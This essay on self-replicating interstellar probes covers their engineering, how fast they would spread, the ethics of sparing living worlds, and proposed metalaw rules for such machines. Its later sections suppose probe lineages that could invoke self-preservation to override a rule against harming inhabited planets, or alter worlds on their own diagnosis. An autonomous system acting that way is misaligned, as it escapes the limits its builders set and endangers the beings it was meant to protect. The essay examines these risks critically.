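# Can self-replicating interstellar probes be made to leave living worlds alone?

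## What a self-replicating probe is and how a population of them spreads

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that travels to another star, builds working copies of itself from material it finds there, and sends the copies on to more stars. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out in the 1940s how a machine could reproduce. Nobody has built one. The idea is appealing because a single launch could in principle lead to a visit to every star in the Galaxy.

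After a few rounds of copying, almost every probe would be one that no person had built or inspected, working light-years from anyone who could correct it. Some of the places it could reach might have life. To spare those places, designers would have to give the first probe a protection rule, an instruction carried by that probe and its whole lineage (all its descendants) that specifies which planets and moons the probes must leave alone and what they may not do to them. There are no such probes to observe, so researchers have to use theory, engineering sketches and population models to study whether such a rule could hold.

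### Von Neumann's scheme

A machine that builds a copy of itself needs a description of itself, but a description that had to include itself would never end. Von Neumann avoided this problem by using the description both as instructions to follow and as something to copy. His design has a constructor, which builds whatever a description specifies; a copier, which duplicates any description without interpreting it; and a controller, which runs the other two in turn. The machine also carries a description of these three parts, which does not include the description itself.

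To reproduce, the machine's controller first starts the constructor, which follows the instructions in the description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then starts the copier, which duplicates the description symbol by symbol without acting on the instructions. Finally, the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, which can then reproduce in turn. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Alex Ellery (2022) compares the constructor to the ribosomes that build proteins in a living cell, the description to DNA, and the copier to the enzyme that duplicates DNA.

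The copier duplicates the whole description, so any protection rule the designers write into it passes to every descendant. But any copying error that leaves the machine able to reproduce is passed on too, while damage to a probe's body is not.

### One cycle of Freitas's probe

In von Neumann's simplest model, the machine was a pattern on a grid. It was a box of 80 by 400 squares with a tail of 150,000 squares of instructions, and its parts were ready-made in the squares around it. A probe would have to make its parts out of rock. Robert Freitas (1980) tried to work out what that would require in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*.

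Freitas started from Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for a fusion-powered craft that would fly past Barnard's Star, about six light-years away. He enlarged it so that it could brake at its destination and carry a factory. His version has a mass of 10.7 million tonnes at launch, about 94 per cent of it fuel. It accelerates for four years to 12 per cent of the speed of light, coasts for 43 years and brakes for about four more.

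On arrival the probe goes into orbit around a small moon, perhaps 100 km across, of a giant planet like Jupiter, and lowers a seed factory of about 443 tonnes to the surface. The seed contains nine types of machine, which dig ore, refine it, make parts and assemble them, and for the first 500 years what they mostly make is more machines. The mass of the plant grows exponentially:

M(t) = M₀ e^(Xt)

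Here M₀ is the 443 tonnes of the seed and X is about 1.3 per cent a year. The plant therefore doubles about every 52 years and reaches 346,000 tonnes after five centuries. It then stops growing and spends another 500 years building one new probe, while balloon-borne stations in the giant planet's atmosphere collect the fuel. To get the rarer metals, the diggers must dig through about 60 billion tonnes of ore, which leaves a ring-shaped pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 km in radius. One generation takes about 1,000 years plus the flight. Freitas calculates that without the growth phase, the seed would need 390,000 years to build a probe.

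In this design, von Neumann's description is stored in six memory stores, each holding the full plan of the probe, seed and factory. Freitas estimates the plan at about 9 trillion bits, a little over a terabyte. No store contains a description of its own contents, so a computer copies them onto blank stores before the next launch.

These figures are rough. Freitas scaled most of the masses up from Daedalus, and where nobody had specified the materials, he used US consumption from 1972 to 1976, with some adjustments. The slow pace of one offspring in 500 years is also more a programming choice than a limit, and a different choice would produce a very different population. If the seed grew for 1,000 years instead of 500, the factory would reach 270 million tonnes and could build three probes every two years.

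### From one probe to a galaxy

Suppose that every probe produces r offspring in each generation and itself stays in working order. Each round multiplies the population by 1 + r, so after i generations a single probe has become

P = (1 + r)^i

probes. With two offspring each, 24 generations give 3^24, about 282 billion machines, which is roughly as many as the Galaxy has stars. Ellery arrives at 424 billion for the same case because he adds up the populations of all 24 generations. As a count of machines that includes the survivors again in every round (it would be a fair count of star visits, if parents moved on along with their offspring), but the discrepancy is worth less than half a generation. Larger families do not help much either. To pass 250 billion takes 38 generations with one offspring per probe, 24 with two, 19 with three and 11 with ten.

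The formula doesn't account for where the probes are, which matters because stars close to home soon all have one. For the population to go on tripling, new probes must fly past the occupied systems to empty ones, and a line of descent that crosses the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years in 24 hops needs hops of about 4,000 light-years. If the probes always fly to a neighbour ten light-years away, the crossing takes about 10,000 hops and as many copyings. These figures are only illustrative, but the flight plan determines whether a protection rule has to survive a couple of dozen copyings or thousands.

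Ellery assumes that a probe needs a few years at most to copy itself. Filling the Galaxy then takes only as long as flying across it, which is a million years at a tenth of the speed of light, whatever the value of r. With Freitas's slower factories, a ten-light-year hop takes 100 years of flight and 1,000 years of building, so 10,000 such hops take 11 million years. Freitas estimates that probes travelling at 12 per cent of light speed would explore the whole Galaxy in about 10 million years. Travel time therefore determines how fast the probes spread only when building is quick or the hops are long.

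Slower probes still spread. In *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013), Nicholson and Forgan simulated probes that travel at 0.00003 of light speed, about as fast as Voyager 1, and build their copies in flight, so copying adds no time. Under their own power, the probes visited all 200,000 stars in a simulated box in 5 to 10 million years. Probes that used the gravity of each star to gain speed took about 1 million. The box covers only a small part of the Galaxy. If it is a cube, it is about 190 light-years on each side, and a straight flight across it at the starting speed would take about 6 million years, so here too nearly all the time is spent travelling. The usual range for settling the whole Galaxy, which Nicholson and Forgan take from a 1975 calculation by Michael Hart, is 1 million to 100 million years. All these times are short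 compared with the billions of years Earth has existed.

Probes that do not copy themselves explore the Galaxy much more slowly. Nicholson and Forgan cite simulations by Bjørk in which eight probes with eight subprobes each, travelling at a tenth of light speed, took 292 million years to explore about 4 per cent of it. Over short distances, however, Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, found that simple probes that visit one star each return information faster than self-replicating ones. This held for programmes of up to about 1,000 stars, or 100 light-years. Self-replicating probes beat every alternative they modelled only beyond about a million stars and 1,000 light-years. A society that wanted to explore only nearby stars could therefore do without self-replication, and would not have to control any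 copies.

Distance also delays messages. No signal travels faster than light, so news takes at least one year per light-year to arrive, which is called the light delay. If the builders sent a question to a probe 1,000 light-years away, they would wait at least 2,000 years for the answer, enough time for about two generations of Freitas's design. Nicholson and Forgan gave every simulated probe instant, perfect information about where all the others had been and were going, which they say is unrealistic. They did this because probes with identical programs that meet at one star will choose the same next star, and without communication they may keep travelling as a convoy. Thousands of probes could then arrive at a system with life where the builders had meant to send one.

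### Tipler's argument

Most of the technical literature on these probes grew out of a debate about whether extraterrestrials exist. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used self-replicating probes to extend Hart's older argument that extraterrestrials do not exist because they are not here. In Ellery's account, Tipler argued that any civilisation with the technology would build such probes, since they are the cheapest way to explore. The probes would fill the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age, and would carry on even if their builders died out, so a single such civilisation would be enough. There is no sign of probes in the Solar System, so Tipler concluded that there are no other civilisations. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would never build machines that might mutate or multiply until they consumed the Galaxy. Freitas objected that nobody has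 searched the Solar System well enough to say that it is empty. (He also notes, in the later book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that Tipler was not the first to think of the probes, and that Tipler acknowledged this 13 years afterwards.) The debate led writers on both sides to treat restraint mostly as a clue to whether aliens exist, and much less as something an engineer might have to design. Tipler's inference also weakens if restraint is possible, since a protection rule might have kept probes away from Earth. They could still have mined the asteroid belt, where Ellery proposes to look for traces.

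### How far the engineering has got

"Imminent" is a strong word for Ellery's title to use. He argues that a self-replicating machine mainly needs motors to move matter and active electronics to process information, and that the rest follows from these. His group at Carleton University in Ottawa has 3D-printed a working electric motor, though the prototype still has wound coils and needs some assembly by hand. The group has also laid molten aluminium alloy directly onto silicone plastic, a step towards printing metal and plastic together. It has not yet produced the electronics. Ellery proposes vacuum tubes because they need only a few materials, such as tungsten, nickel and glass, whereas chips need a very demanding factory. As of 2022, his group had not printed a vacuum tube.

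Peter Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, thinks that the hard part is the one that usually gets a single sentence, the step from local rock to finished copy. He published four objections in July 2026:

- Industry on Earth concentrates its ores with gravity, water and air, and an asteroid offers almost none of these.
- Smelting needs furnaces with heat-resistant linings, and the linings themselves come out of a furnace.
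- A 1980 NASA study of a self-replicating factory assumed that the system could make 90 to 96 per cent of its own components, with the rest coming from home. The missing few per cent are the hardest items: semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors, insulation.
- Machines age. The longest record in space is Voyager's, about 50 years, and Marinko has in mind voyages of tens of thousands.

He grants that physics does not forbid the probe, and asks for a proper process flowsheet that would prove him wrong.

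Some readers replied under the article that nickel-iron asteroids contain ready metal, that a rotating section can substitute for gravity, and that carbon-rich asteroids hold the raw material for plastics. One saw no problem in drawing the flowsheets but did not supply any. A reader with a background in the semiconductor industry agreed that semiconductors are by far the biggest hurdle. Ellery's paper from four years earlier also partly addresses Marinko's objections. It describes a route that purifies iron and nickel as gases below 200 °C, without a smelting furnace, and uses silicones or glass for insulation. But this is a list of reactions for a system still under development, and nobody has yet run such a chain from raw rock to a finished machine. Marinko's point about closure seems to hold for now. If it always holds, every lineage of probes would end when its imported parts ran out.

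Marinko's point about ageing depends on the probe's speed. Freitas's probe spends about 50 years on the way to Barnard's Star, no longer than Voyager has already lasted, though its factory must then run for a millennium. A hop of 4,000 light-years at a tenth of light speed takes 40,000 years, which is the kind of voyage Marinko doubts. If he is right, designers will have to prefer short hops, which mean copying the probes thousands of times.

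### What a constraint can limit

A protection rule could act at several points in Freitas's cycle. When the probe's computer selects a target, a rule could exclude whole star systems or only certain planets. Probes also need limits on what they do after they arrive, because in Freitas's design they may mine and also send out orbiters, balloons and surface landers to look for life, and a lander can contaminate what it came to study. A rule could limit how many tonnes of ore and fuel they take, even from a lifeless moon. It could also limit the number of probes, which depends on the offspring per factory and the number of generations.

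Limiting where probes go, how much material each one takes, or how many there are does little to limit the other two. Probes that never touch an inhabited planet may still use up its moons. Even if each probe digs only one modest pit, there may be 282 billion others doing the same. A strict cap on numbers doesn't protect a living world if one of the few permitted probes lands on it.

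## Which worlds should be left alone, and why

Before designers could write a protection rule, they would have to decide which worlds it should cover. Only moral argument can settle that, not measurement, and nearly all of the argument so far concerns Mars. Most of it comes from environmental philosophy, as Schwartz (2013) notes, and is about whether human settlers may change that one planet. But if the designers of a self-replicating probe were wrong about whether microbes deserve protection, its descendants would repeat the mistake wherever they found microbes.

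Much of the dispute comes from mixing up different reasons for sparing something. A thing has moral standing if we can wrong it, as we can wrong a person. It has final value if it is worth keeping for its own sake, even if it cannot be wronged. Many people think of a species or a great canyon this way. It has instrumental value if it is useful for something else, such as research.

### Persons, animals and microbes

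Probes would have to leave the fewest worlds alone if only persons counted, meaning beings of any species that can reason. Lupisella (2005), in *The Value of Martian Microbes*, calls this view "rational-centric" and puts it at one end of the range of opinion at a series of American workshops on extraterrestrial life. At the other end were "cosmocentric" views, which treat value in broader cosmic terms.

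Even the worlds on the short list may be hard to leave alone. In *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences*, the former diplomat Michael Michaud (2013) points out that most writing about contact assumes that the aliens are more advanced and come to us. If we send the probes, we may be the more advanced side, and astronomers may be unable to detect a pre-industrial society before a probe arrives. Just seeing the probe could harm the inhabitants, because they would learn that someone else had mastered interstellar flight and might feel vulnerable. To leave such a society alone, a probe would have to avoid being seen as well as avoid landing.

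If what matters is sentience, the ability to feel pain and pleasure, then probes should also leave worlds with animals alone. In *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets*, the physicist Claudius Gros (2016) dates the emergence of life on Earth to about 3.5 billion years ago and the Cambrian explosion, when most kinds of animal appeared, to 540 to 520 million years ago. Animals have therefore existed for only about 15 per cent of the time that Earth has had life, and humans for less than 0.01 per cent. Nobody knows whether life on other planets follows a similar timetable, but if it does, most of the living worlds that probes find will have only microbes, and the designers' decision about microbes will determine how probes treat them.

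In *Duties to Extraterrestrial Microscopic Organisms*, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell (2005) argues that microbes deserve moral consideration. Under his ethic, which he calls "teloempathy", any organism with interests deserves it, and a rudimentary kind of striving is enough to have interests. He treats life unrelated to Earth's the same as life related to it. Cockell calls protecting individual microbes an impossible task in *The value of microorganisms*, and he accepts in *Planetary protection* that the ethic can only be theoretical for individual microbes. In later work he proposes a sliding scale, on which people may kill microbes for important human ends but not when a reasonable effort would avoid it.

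Someone who bases moral standing on sentience will answer that a bacterium has no feelings. The sliding scale is awkward too. Few people think that some humans have more moral standing than others because they meet the criteria more fully, so it is odd to grade humans and bacteria that way. Final value does come in degrees, and it fits Cockell's other reasons better. He values microbes because they may evolve into complex life and because the scale and age of their ecosystems inspire awe, and these are reasons to value a microbial world whether or not microbes can be wronged.

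Another approach is to protect species and ecosystems instead of single organisms. In 1949 the American conservationist Aldo Leopold argued for a "land ethic", which extends moral concern to whole communities of soil, water, plants and animals. *Toward a Martian Land Ethic* (York, 2005) applies the idea to Mars. The philosopher Tony Milligan, discussing a crash that left tardigrades (hardy microscopic animals) on the Moon, likewise considers microbial life in the aggregate, without giving rights to individual microbes. This approach protects the same worlds as an ethic that values each microbe, but it would allow a lander to crush a million native cells if the ecosystem suffered no noticeable harm, and forbid it to carry a single hardy spore from another planet that might ruin the ecosystem.

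### Worlds without life

The environmental philosopher Holmes Rolston (1986), in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, objects to any list made up only of living worlds. Mars did not fail to be Earth, he argues, any more than a rock fails to be a tree. He wants people to respect "formed integrity", by which he means whatever natural forces have shaped into something distinctive, and he gives six rules for finding it. People should respect:

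- places that deserve a proper name for what they are in themselves
- exotic extremes, such as volcanoes of ice
- places that preserve a lot of history
- places that are active, or might become creative
- places of beauty
- places that change how people see the universe

Rolston accepts the exploitation of space, and he thinks that meteoroids, dust clouds and lava flows mostly have too little integrity to need protection. He would let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on the Moon's Mare Imbrium but not in the crater Tycho, which is of more historical interest. A probe that needed one dull moon for its factory could probably find one. But its designers would have to make such choices in advance, for planets that nobody had seen. Rolston thinks it would be more foolish to pick nature reserves in the Solar System now than it would have been for Columbus to worry about where America's national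 parks should go.

Lindquist (2022) argues that Mars has moral status because it is irreplaceable and no outside purpose governs it. Terraforming Mars, or altering its environment so that life from elsewhere can live there, would then be wrong without strong enough reasons. But every asteroid is also one of a kind and serves no purpose, so on a strict reading a probe would need a special justification for each mine. Most environmental ethics is more permissive. Fogg (1999) compared four theories and found that only preservationism, the one closest to Rolston's, could condemn settling a lifeless world.

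Some lifeless worlds might later host life. Rolston's rule about creativity covers places that may become habitats late in the Sun's life. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) calls a planet's ability to produce new forms of life "genesity", and recommends that technology build on what a planet already offers instead of wiping it out. Genesity comes in degrees and extends to technical objects, so on this view the probes themselves might count as valuable new forms. For a world with only prebiotic chemistry (the carbon reactions that may precede life), the case for protection depends on how often such chemistry leads to life, which nobody knows. Life might take hundreds of millions of years to appear, but one contaminated lander could end the process for good, because its microbes might consume the ingredients.

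There is a scientific reason to protect a world that needs no theory of value. Stoner (2022), in *The Ethics of Terraforming*, imagines biologists who find an island of living dinosaurs and kill them all for dissection. Even if we ignore the animals' welfare, this would be an outrage, because it would prevent every other study of them. Stoner's principle is that researchers may not use a method that rules out later research. He includes research that nobody has yet imagined, so a world never quite loses this protection, even after people have studied it.

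Gros (2019), in *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ*, thinks that the scientific reason for protecting other worlds no longer applies at interstellar distances. Planetary protection, the existing rules against biological contamination by space missions, began mainly as a way to keep worlds fit for study. A craft able to stop at another star would take millennia to get there, and by then, he expects, scientists will understand nearly all the routes by which life can begin, so there would be little left to learn on site. That is a bold forecast, because all known life on Earth appears to share a single ancestor, which gives scientists only one example to work from. Gros also assumes that nobody will ever send a laboratory so far. Self-replicating probes would put one in every system they reached, which would restore the scientific reason for protecting the worlds there.

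### The dispute over microbes on Mars

Nobody has found life on Mars, but the possibility has produced the most detailed argument about what people would owe to it. Carl Sagan gave the best-known answer in *Cosmos*, where he wrote that if there is life on Mars, people should do nothing with the planet: "Mars then belongs to the Martians, even if the Martians are only microbes." The Marginalian's *Carl Sagan’s Message to Mars Explorers, with a Gentle Warning* (2012) quotes more of the passage, in which Sagan reasons that an independent biology on a nearby planet is a treasure, and that preserving it must come before any other use of Mars. His argument therefore rests on the value of Martian life, although he speaks of ownership.

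Whether extraterrestrial life had an independent origin matters a great deal. People deliberately kill microbes on Earth, but Lupisella finds it intuitively reasonable to value extraterrestrial ones differently, especially if they had a separate origin. Cockell, in *Originism*, replies that a different biochemistry gives no reason by itself for a different moral status, though he sees several other positions that might lead people to treat life with a separate origin differently. Reason's *Does Mars Have Rights?* considers the possibility that Martian life shares an origin with life on Earth because meteorites carried it from one planet to the other. In that case there would probably be less to learn from it, and terraforming Mars would differ little from moving into an uninhabited ecosystem on Earth. This exception would be of little use to designers of interstellar probes, because rocks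 pass far less easily between stars than between neighbouring planets.

The philosopher Kelly Smith calls Sagan's position "Mariomania". In Smith's view, moral standing has no degrees and nothing can outweigh it, so if Martian microbes had the same standing as people, nobody could ever set priorities between the two. Smith also surveyed laypeople and professional ethicists and found little support for Sagan's position. But a survey cannot show that a moral view is false, and Smith's main argument works only against the claim that microbes have moral standing. Someone who thinks a microbial biosphere has great value for its own sake can weigh that value against human interests, and may still conclude that the biosphere should come first on Mars.

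Christopher McKay, a NASA astrobiologist, agrees with Sagan that Martian life would matter but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that if Mars has life that arose separately from Earth's and is dormant or barely surviving, people should help it. They could warm the planet and thicken its air until the native organisms could spread and diversify. His *Planetary ecosynthesis on Mars* (2010) links the idea to restoration ecology, the repair of damaged ecosystems on Earth.

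Stoner surveys three arguments against terraforming Mars and three in favour, including a duty to restore ecosystems that Mars may once have had, and concludes that the arguments against are stronger. Warming would affect the entire planet, and he cites a prediction that it would flood the lowlands and erode the highlands, destroying much of the evidence about Mars's past and many places of the kind that people preserve on Earth. He also sees in some of the enthusiasm for terraforming the arrogance of colonists who thought they understood a new land well enough to rearrange it. Stoner grants that a humbler project might avoid this last criticism, and McKay's has a better claim than most to be such a project because it is meant to benefit the Martians. But organisms that have survived billions of years of cold and drought may be adapted to those conditions, so a warmer, wetter Mars might suit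 some and kill others.

A team warming Mars could at least stop if something went wrong, but nobody would be there to stop a probe hundreds of light-years away. Sagan's rule requires the probe only to keep out, whereas McKay's would require it to work out whether the native microbes are struggling, what they need, and how helping them would affect other life there. A lineage of probes allowed to help would in effect be allowed to alter any living world based on its own diagnosis.

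### Seeding planets that are habitable only briefly

Gros goes further with the Genesis project and proposes to start life where there is none. On Earth it took billions of years to get from the first cells to animals, and many planets may not stay habitable that long, for example because their star brightens or another planet disturbs their orbit. He calls a planet transiently habitable if it stays habitable for between a few hundred million and about two billion years. An uncrewed craft would carry a gene laboratory and a databank of genomes, make microbes in orbit, and drop them to the surface in tiny capsules, perhaps over several centuries. The aim is to bring the planet to roughly the state of Earth before the Cambrian explosion, skipping about three billion years of evolution. Gros says explicitly that none of this is for human benefit.

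The craft would not copy itself, but its cargo would, and the craft would decide whether to release it. Gros does not want the craft to wait for instructions from Earth, because he doubts that any human institution would last the thousands of years involved. So he has to set the rule beforehand, and his rule is that the craft should not seed a planet if it detects higher life from orbit.

He supports the condition with an argument from immunology. Plant and animal immune systems work by recognising certain products of microbes, and if defences evolve only against threats that are present, they may fail to recognise alien microbes. If two complex biospheres met, his best case is a mass extinction from which life recovers in 1 to 10 million years, and his worst is the loss of more or less every multicellular organism on the planet. Nobody can test this at present. Human settlers and their crops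 would face the same danger, so even someone indifferent to alien animals could accept it as a reason to stay away.

Gros is less certain about planets that already have microbes. In 2016 he admits that seeding could destroy much of the native life, and he treats the choice as a matter of balance. In 2019 he argues that replacing simple microbes with more advanced ones might be acceptable, but then says that a mission would abort if it detected any life from orbit, and that complex life on one planet should put the whole system off limits. Aborting for any life seems inconsistent with his reasons for allowing microbes to be replaced. He says that nobody mourns the bacteria they kill by brushing their teeth, and that native microbes on a short-lived planet may never have time to become complex, whereas the introduced ones might. He also argues that if the Galaxy has billions of microbial planets,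 seeding a few of them would cause little loss.

I think these reasons are weaker than they look for machines that copy themselves.

Seeding a planet with fitter organisms could wipe out all its native life, whereas brushing one's teeth kills only some bacteria. Whether the native life will run out of time depends on how fast life evolves elsewhere, and Gros himself says that nobody knows whether evolution on Earth was fast or slow by comparison. The appeal to large numbers also assumes that people will seed a few planets and then stop. A lineage of self-replicating probes would be permitted to seed every microbial planet it reached, so there would be no guarantee that the billions of others stayed untouched.

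Oxygen may be a reason to leave a planet alone or to seed it, depending on where the oxygen came from. In 2016 Gros advised against seeding oxygen-rich planets, because they can be expected to develop complex life by themselves. In 2019 he named some of them as prime targets. Planets of small, dim stars go through a long, hot early period in which starlight splits their water, the hydrogen escapes and most of the oxygen stays behind. So much oxygen may prevent life from ever starting, because the building blocks of cells take about 13 times as much energy to make in its presence. If Gros is right, such planets are habitable but sterile. A probe would therefore have to determine where a planet's oxygen came from before deciding whether to seed it.

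### The price of unused worlds

Protecting a world means that nobody can use it. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that if an average star can support 10 billion people, the supercluster of galaxies around the Milky Way could hold 10^23, and every second of delay in settling it forgoes about 10^14 lives. A permanent ban is worse than a delay. As an illustration, if a planet with only microbes on it could support 10 billion people for a billion years, protecting it would forgo 10^17 lives of a century each, for the sake of organisms that will never know it. That is roughly a million times as many people as have ever been born. Anyone who thinks that possible future lives count for much has to take that loss seriously. Later generations could not quickly lift the ban either, because signals to the probes can't travel faster than light.

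One response is that nobody wrongs people by failing to create them. That is a respectable view, but it is as contested as anything in ethics, and a better reply accepts Bostrom's premise and disputes the price. Those 10 billion people do not need that planet. They could live in habitats made from asteroids and lifeless moons around the same star. Earth makes up about 0.2 per cent of the mass of the Sun's planets and catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light. (Most of the remaining mass is gas, and Earth has about half the rock in the inner Solar System, but Freitas's probe needs only part of one small moon.)

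How many resources a ban would put off limits also depends on how common living worlds are. Gros cites estimates of about 0.06 habitable planets per Sun-like star and 0.12 to 0.24 per red dwarf, the most common kind of star. Suppose there are 0.2 per star, never two in one system, and that all of them have life, which is surely too generous. If other systems resemble ours, a ban on those planets alone would withhold less than 0.05% of all planetary material. A ban on their whole systems would close one system in five to probes. If only one habitable planet in a thousand has life, the wider ban would close only one system in 5,000. On these illustrative figures, the loss of resources seems to be a strong objection to closing whole systems if living worlds are common, but a weak objection to sparing only the living planets.

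Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of human extinction matters more than settling space quickly. He calculated that cutting that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A strict maximiser could still want the last fraction of a per cent, and arithmetic alone will not change that.

### Suffering in the wild

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng concluded in 1995 that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment in nature. This challenges people who want to leave animal worlds alone, because they usually assume that the animals are better off that way. In a stable population, each parent leaves on average one offspring that survives to replace it, yet many animals produce thousands or millions. Nearly all of these young starve, fall ill or get eaten soon after birth. If they can feel, most lives may consist of little except an early and painful death, and this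 might continue on a planet for hundreds of millions of years. Most people would not consider it neutral to watch a human famine and do nothing, so on this argument a permanent order to stay away is a decision to let the suffering continue.

The premise is weaker than it first appeared. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found an error in the 1995 model, and the corrected model does not show whether suffering or enjoyment predominates. Many of the young may also die before they can feel anything. There is no evidence about animals on other planets, and the probes' designers would have to decide before anyone had seen one. Those animals may not be happy, but the designers would know too little to justify rebuilding their ecosystem, particularly if foreign microbes could kill them all. A rule for probes need not bind later visitors who know enough to intervene well. If the pessimists are right, though,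 animals would go on suffering until those visitors arrived.

The argument has more force against seeding. Gros hopes that his microbes will eventually lead to something like the Cambrian explosion, which would mean animals, and with them hunger, disease and predators. Whoever started that process might have a duty of care towards the results, which a craft designed to be launched and forgotten could not meet. Someone who gives priority to preventing suffering therefore has reason to forbid a thing on sterile planets that most defenders of life would allow. (The same reasoning could make the destruction of a microbial world look like a benefit, which many people will take as a sign that it leaves something out.)

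### Where the positions agree

The table applies each position separately. "Use" means probes may mine and build there, within any limits on quantity, such as the proposal to exploit no more than an eighth of the Solar System.

| What matters | Technological society | Animals | Microbes only | Prebiotic chemistry | Sterile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons only | Leave alone | Use | Use | Use | Use |
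| Sentient animals | Leave alone | Leave alone | Use | Use | Use |
| Every living thing | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Use | Use |
| Species and ecosystems | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Use | Use |
| Natural formations | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone where active or distinctive | Use, except distinctive places |
| Life that might still arise | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Use, unless it may become habitable |
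| Scientific value | Leave alone until studied | Leave alone until studied | Leave alone until studied | Leave alone until studied | Use, except rare or informative places |
| Most future lives | Weigh the inhabitants against the gain | Weigh the animals against the gain | Use | Use | Use |
| Least suffering | Leave alone unless help is safe | Leave alone unless help is safe | Use, but do not seed | Use, but do not seed | Use, but do not seed |

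The positions in the table mostly agree on the cases at its two ends. Nearly all of them hold that probes should stay away from a technological society, and all of them allow probes to mine ordinary sterile rock. There is almost as much agreement on avoiding worlds with animals, because even people who count only persons would want to study the animals and would have to fear their microbes.

The positions split most evenly over microbial worlds, which may be the most common living worlds. Those who want to use such a planet can get nearly everything they want from lifeless matter in the same system, while those who want to protect it have no substitute if a probe destroys it. This favours a rule that keeps probes from landing on, mining or seeding any world with life, including microbes, but lets them use the rest of the system. The case for also protecting prebiotic worlds is weaker, because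 it depends on an unknown chance that life will ever begin there.

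## Turning the principle into instructions for a machine

People can follow an instruction to leave living worlds alone without much explanation, because they know roughly what the speaker means. A probe's computer has only its program and its instrument readings, and nobody has yet written a complete protection rule for such a machine. Existing proposals include general principles for dealing with extraterrestrials, several of them by lawyers, and one detailed operating plan on a blog. The evidence on how such rules would work consists of arguments and one small robot experiment.

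### What a probe would have to know

At an astronautical congress in Rome in 1956, the Washington lawyer Andrew Haley made an early attempt to write a rule for relations between humans and any other intelligent beings, a field of law he called metalaw. Time magazine reported his warning that the golden rule may not work with other "forms of existence", because what suits humans might injure or kill them. His replacement, the Great Rule, was "Do unto others as they would have you do unto them."

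To obey the Great Rule, a probe would have to know that a planet has inhabitants, that they have wishes, and what those wishes are. Freitas (1977), in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, points out that nobody can learn what aliens want without interacting with them, and the interaction may do damage. If the inhabitants want no contact, the probe can learn this only by contacting them. The rule also gives no guidance about microbes, which have no wishes.

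Haley wrote a stricter rule about landing, reprinted in Freitas's *Xenology* (1979). If there is reason to believe that a planet has life, no ship from Earth may land until the inhabitants have invited it and its crew have satisfied themselves that landing will injure neither side. A machine could easily follow the invitation requirement, since it only has to wait. But microbes can't send an invitation, so the rule, read literally, permanently bars landing on any planet with only microbial life. Haley was probably not thinking of microbes, though people who want to protect them may welcome this result.

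The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan went further in 1970 and derived eleven metalaws in order of precedence. A ranked list suits a computer because it always settles which of two conflicting rules comes first. The second metalaw excuses a race from any rule that it could obey only by practical suicide. The fifth forbids acts that harm another race, and the sixth entitles every race to its own living space. However, the metalaws apply only to partners with certain traits, including consciousness, free will and empathy. A probe would have to test for those traits from orbit, and there is no agreed test for them even on Earth. The ranking is also a problem, because if a lineage of probes counts as a race and would die out without metal from an inhabited planet, the second metalaw releases it from the fifth.

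In *Metalaw*, Bohlander finds similar conflicts. Fasan's right of self-defence, combined with the priority he gives to preserving a race over developing it, might justify exterminating the other side, and no higher authority exists to settle the dispute. Bohlander also argues that Haley's rule cancels itself out when both sides apply it, because each must give the other what it wants and neither may insist on its own wishes. Designers could avoid this second problem by building a probe with no wishes of its own.

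Michaud suggests a narrower rule, which would extend existing planetary protection so that a probe does not land on a planet suspected to have life, or enter its atmosphere. A probe could obey this with much less knowledge, because it would only have to suspect life, without establishing that anything there is conscious. It would still need instruments that can detect signs of life. Michaud worries that designers will choose instruments to suit their own assumptions about life, and that a probe might then report a living planet as lifeless and clear the way for colonists. He mostly asks questions about planets with intelligent life, but he cites Stephen Dole and Isaac Asimov, who wanted prolonged study followed by a decision either to make contact or to leave without a trace. A probe 500 light-years from home would have to make that decision itself.

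Michaud's firmest advice is never to give such machines the ability to reproduce. A reader replied that any machine clever enough to build machines already has that ability. If so, "do not reproduce" is another instruction the machine must follow, and compliance is no easier to guarantee than with the others.

Self-replicating probes could do harm as well as good as they spread across the Galaxy, and Cooper (2014) argues in *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes* that we must take responsibility for their actions. A computer can't execute that principle, but it suggests that the instructions should limit the machine's discretion, because builders can hardly answer for behaviour they had no way to foresee.

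The most detailed proposal is Steve Watson's *A Plan of Operations for a Von Neumann* (2026), published on his blog. His probe copies itself, hides in a planetary system and waits for inhabitants it can talk to. It must do nothing to jeopardise humanity, harm "actual or potential" extraterrestrial intelligence, or jeopardise itself. Watson regards the probe as having interests of its own, which brings back Bohlander's problem of two parties with wishes. Before each launch, the parent observes the target system and assigns it to one of six cases. Case 1 has no signs of life, Case 2 has life without technology, Case 3 has a pre-industrial society, Case 4 has an industrial one, and Cases 5 and 6 have travel between planets. When the new probe arrives, it checks the assignment from the outer system. It also mines there, and stays out of the inner system until it is able to leave immediately.

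A computer can use a sorting scheme like this, but how well it protects a planet of microbes depends on the meaning of "potential". Any such planet might produce an intelligent species in a few billion years, so the word could give every living world nearly complete protection. Watson interprets it more narrowly. In Case 2, his probe may spread landers over the surface as long as they are discreet and out of reach of any pre-technological inhabitants. He sets no condition about contamination, so a planet of microbes gets hardly any protection.

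In Case 4, the probe sends several asteroids close past the inhabited planet and watches for a response, to find out how close it can safely come itself. Watson thinks interception is very unlikely, and harmless if it happens. But one of his sub-rules is that the probe must not appear to be an imminent threat, and an industrial society that saw several asteroids pass close to its planet might well feel threatened. A human operator would probably notice this conflict, but a program working through the table of cases would not detect it unless someone had included a check for it.

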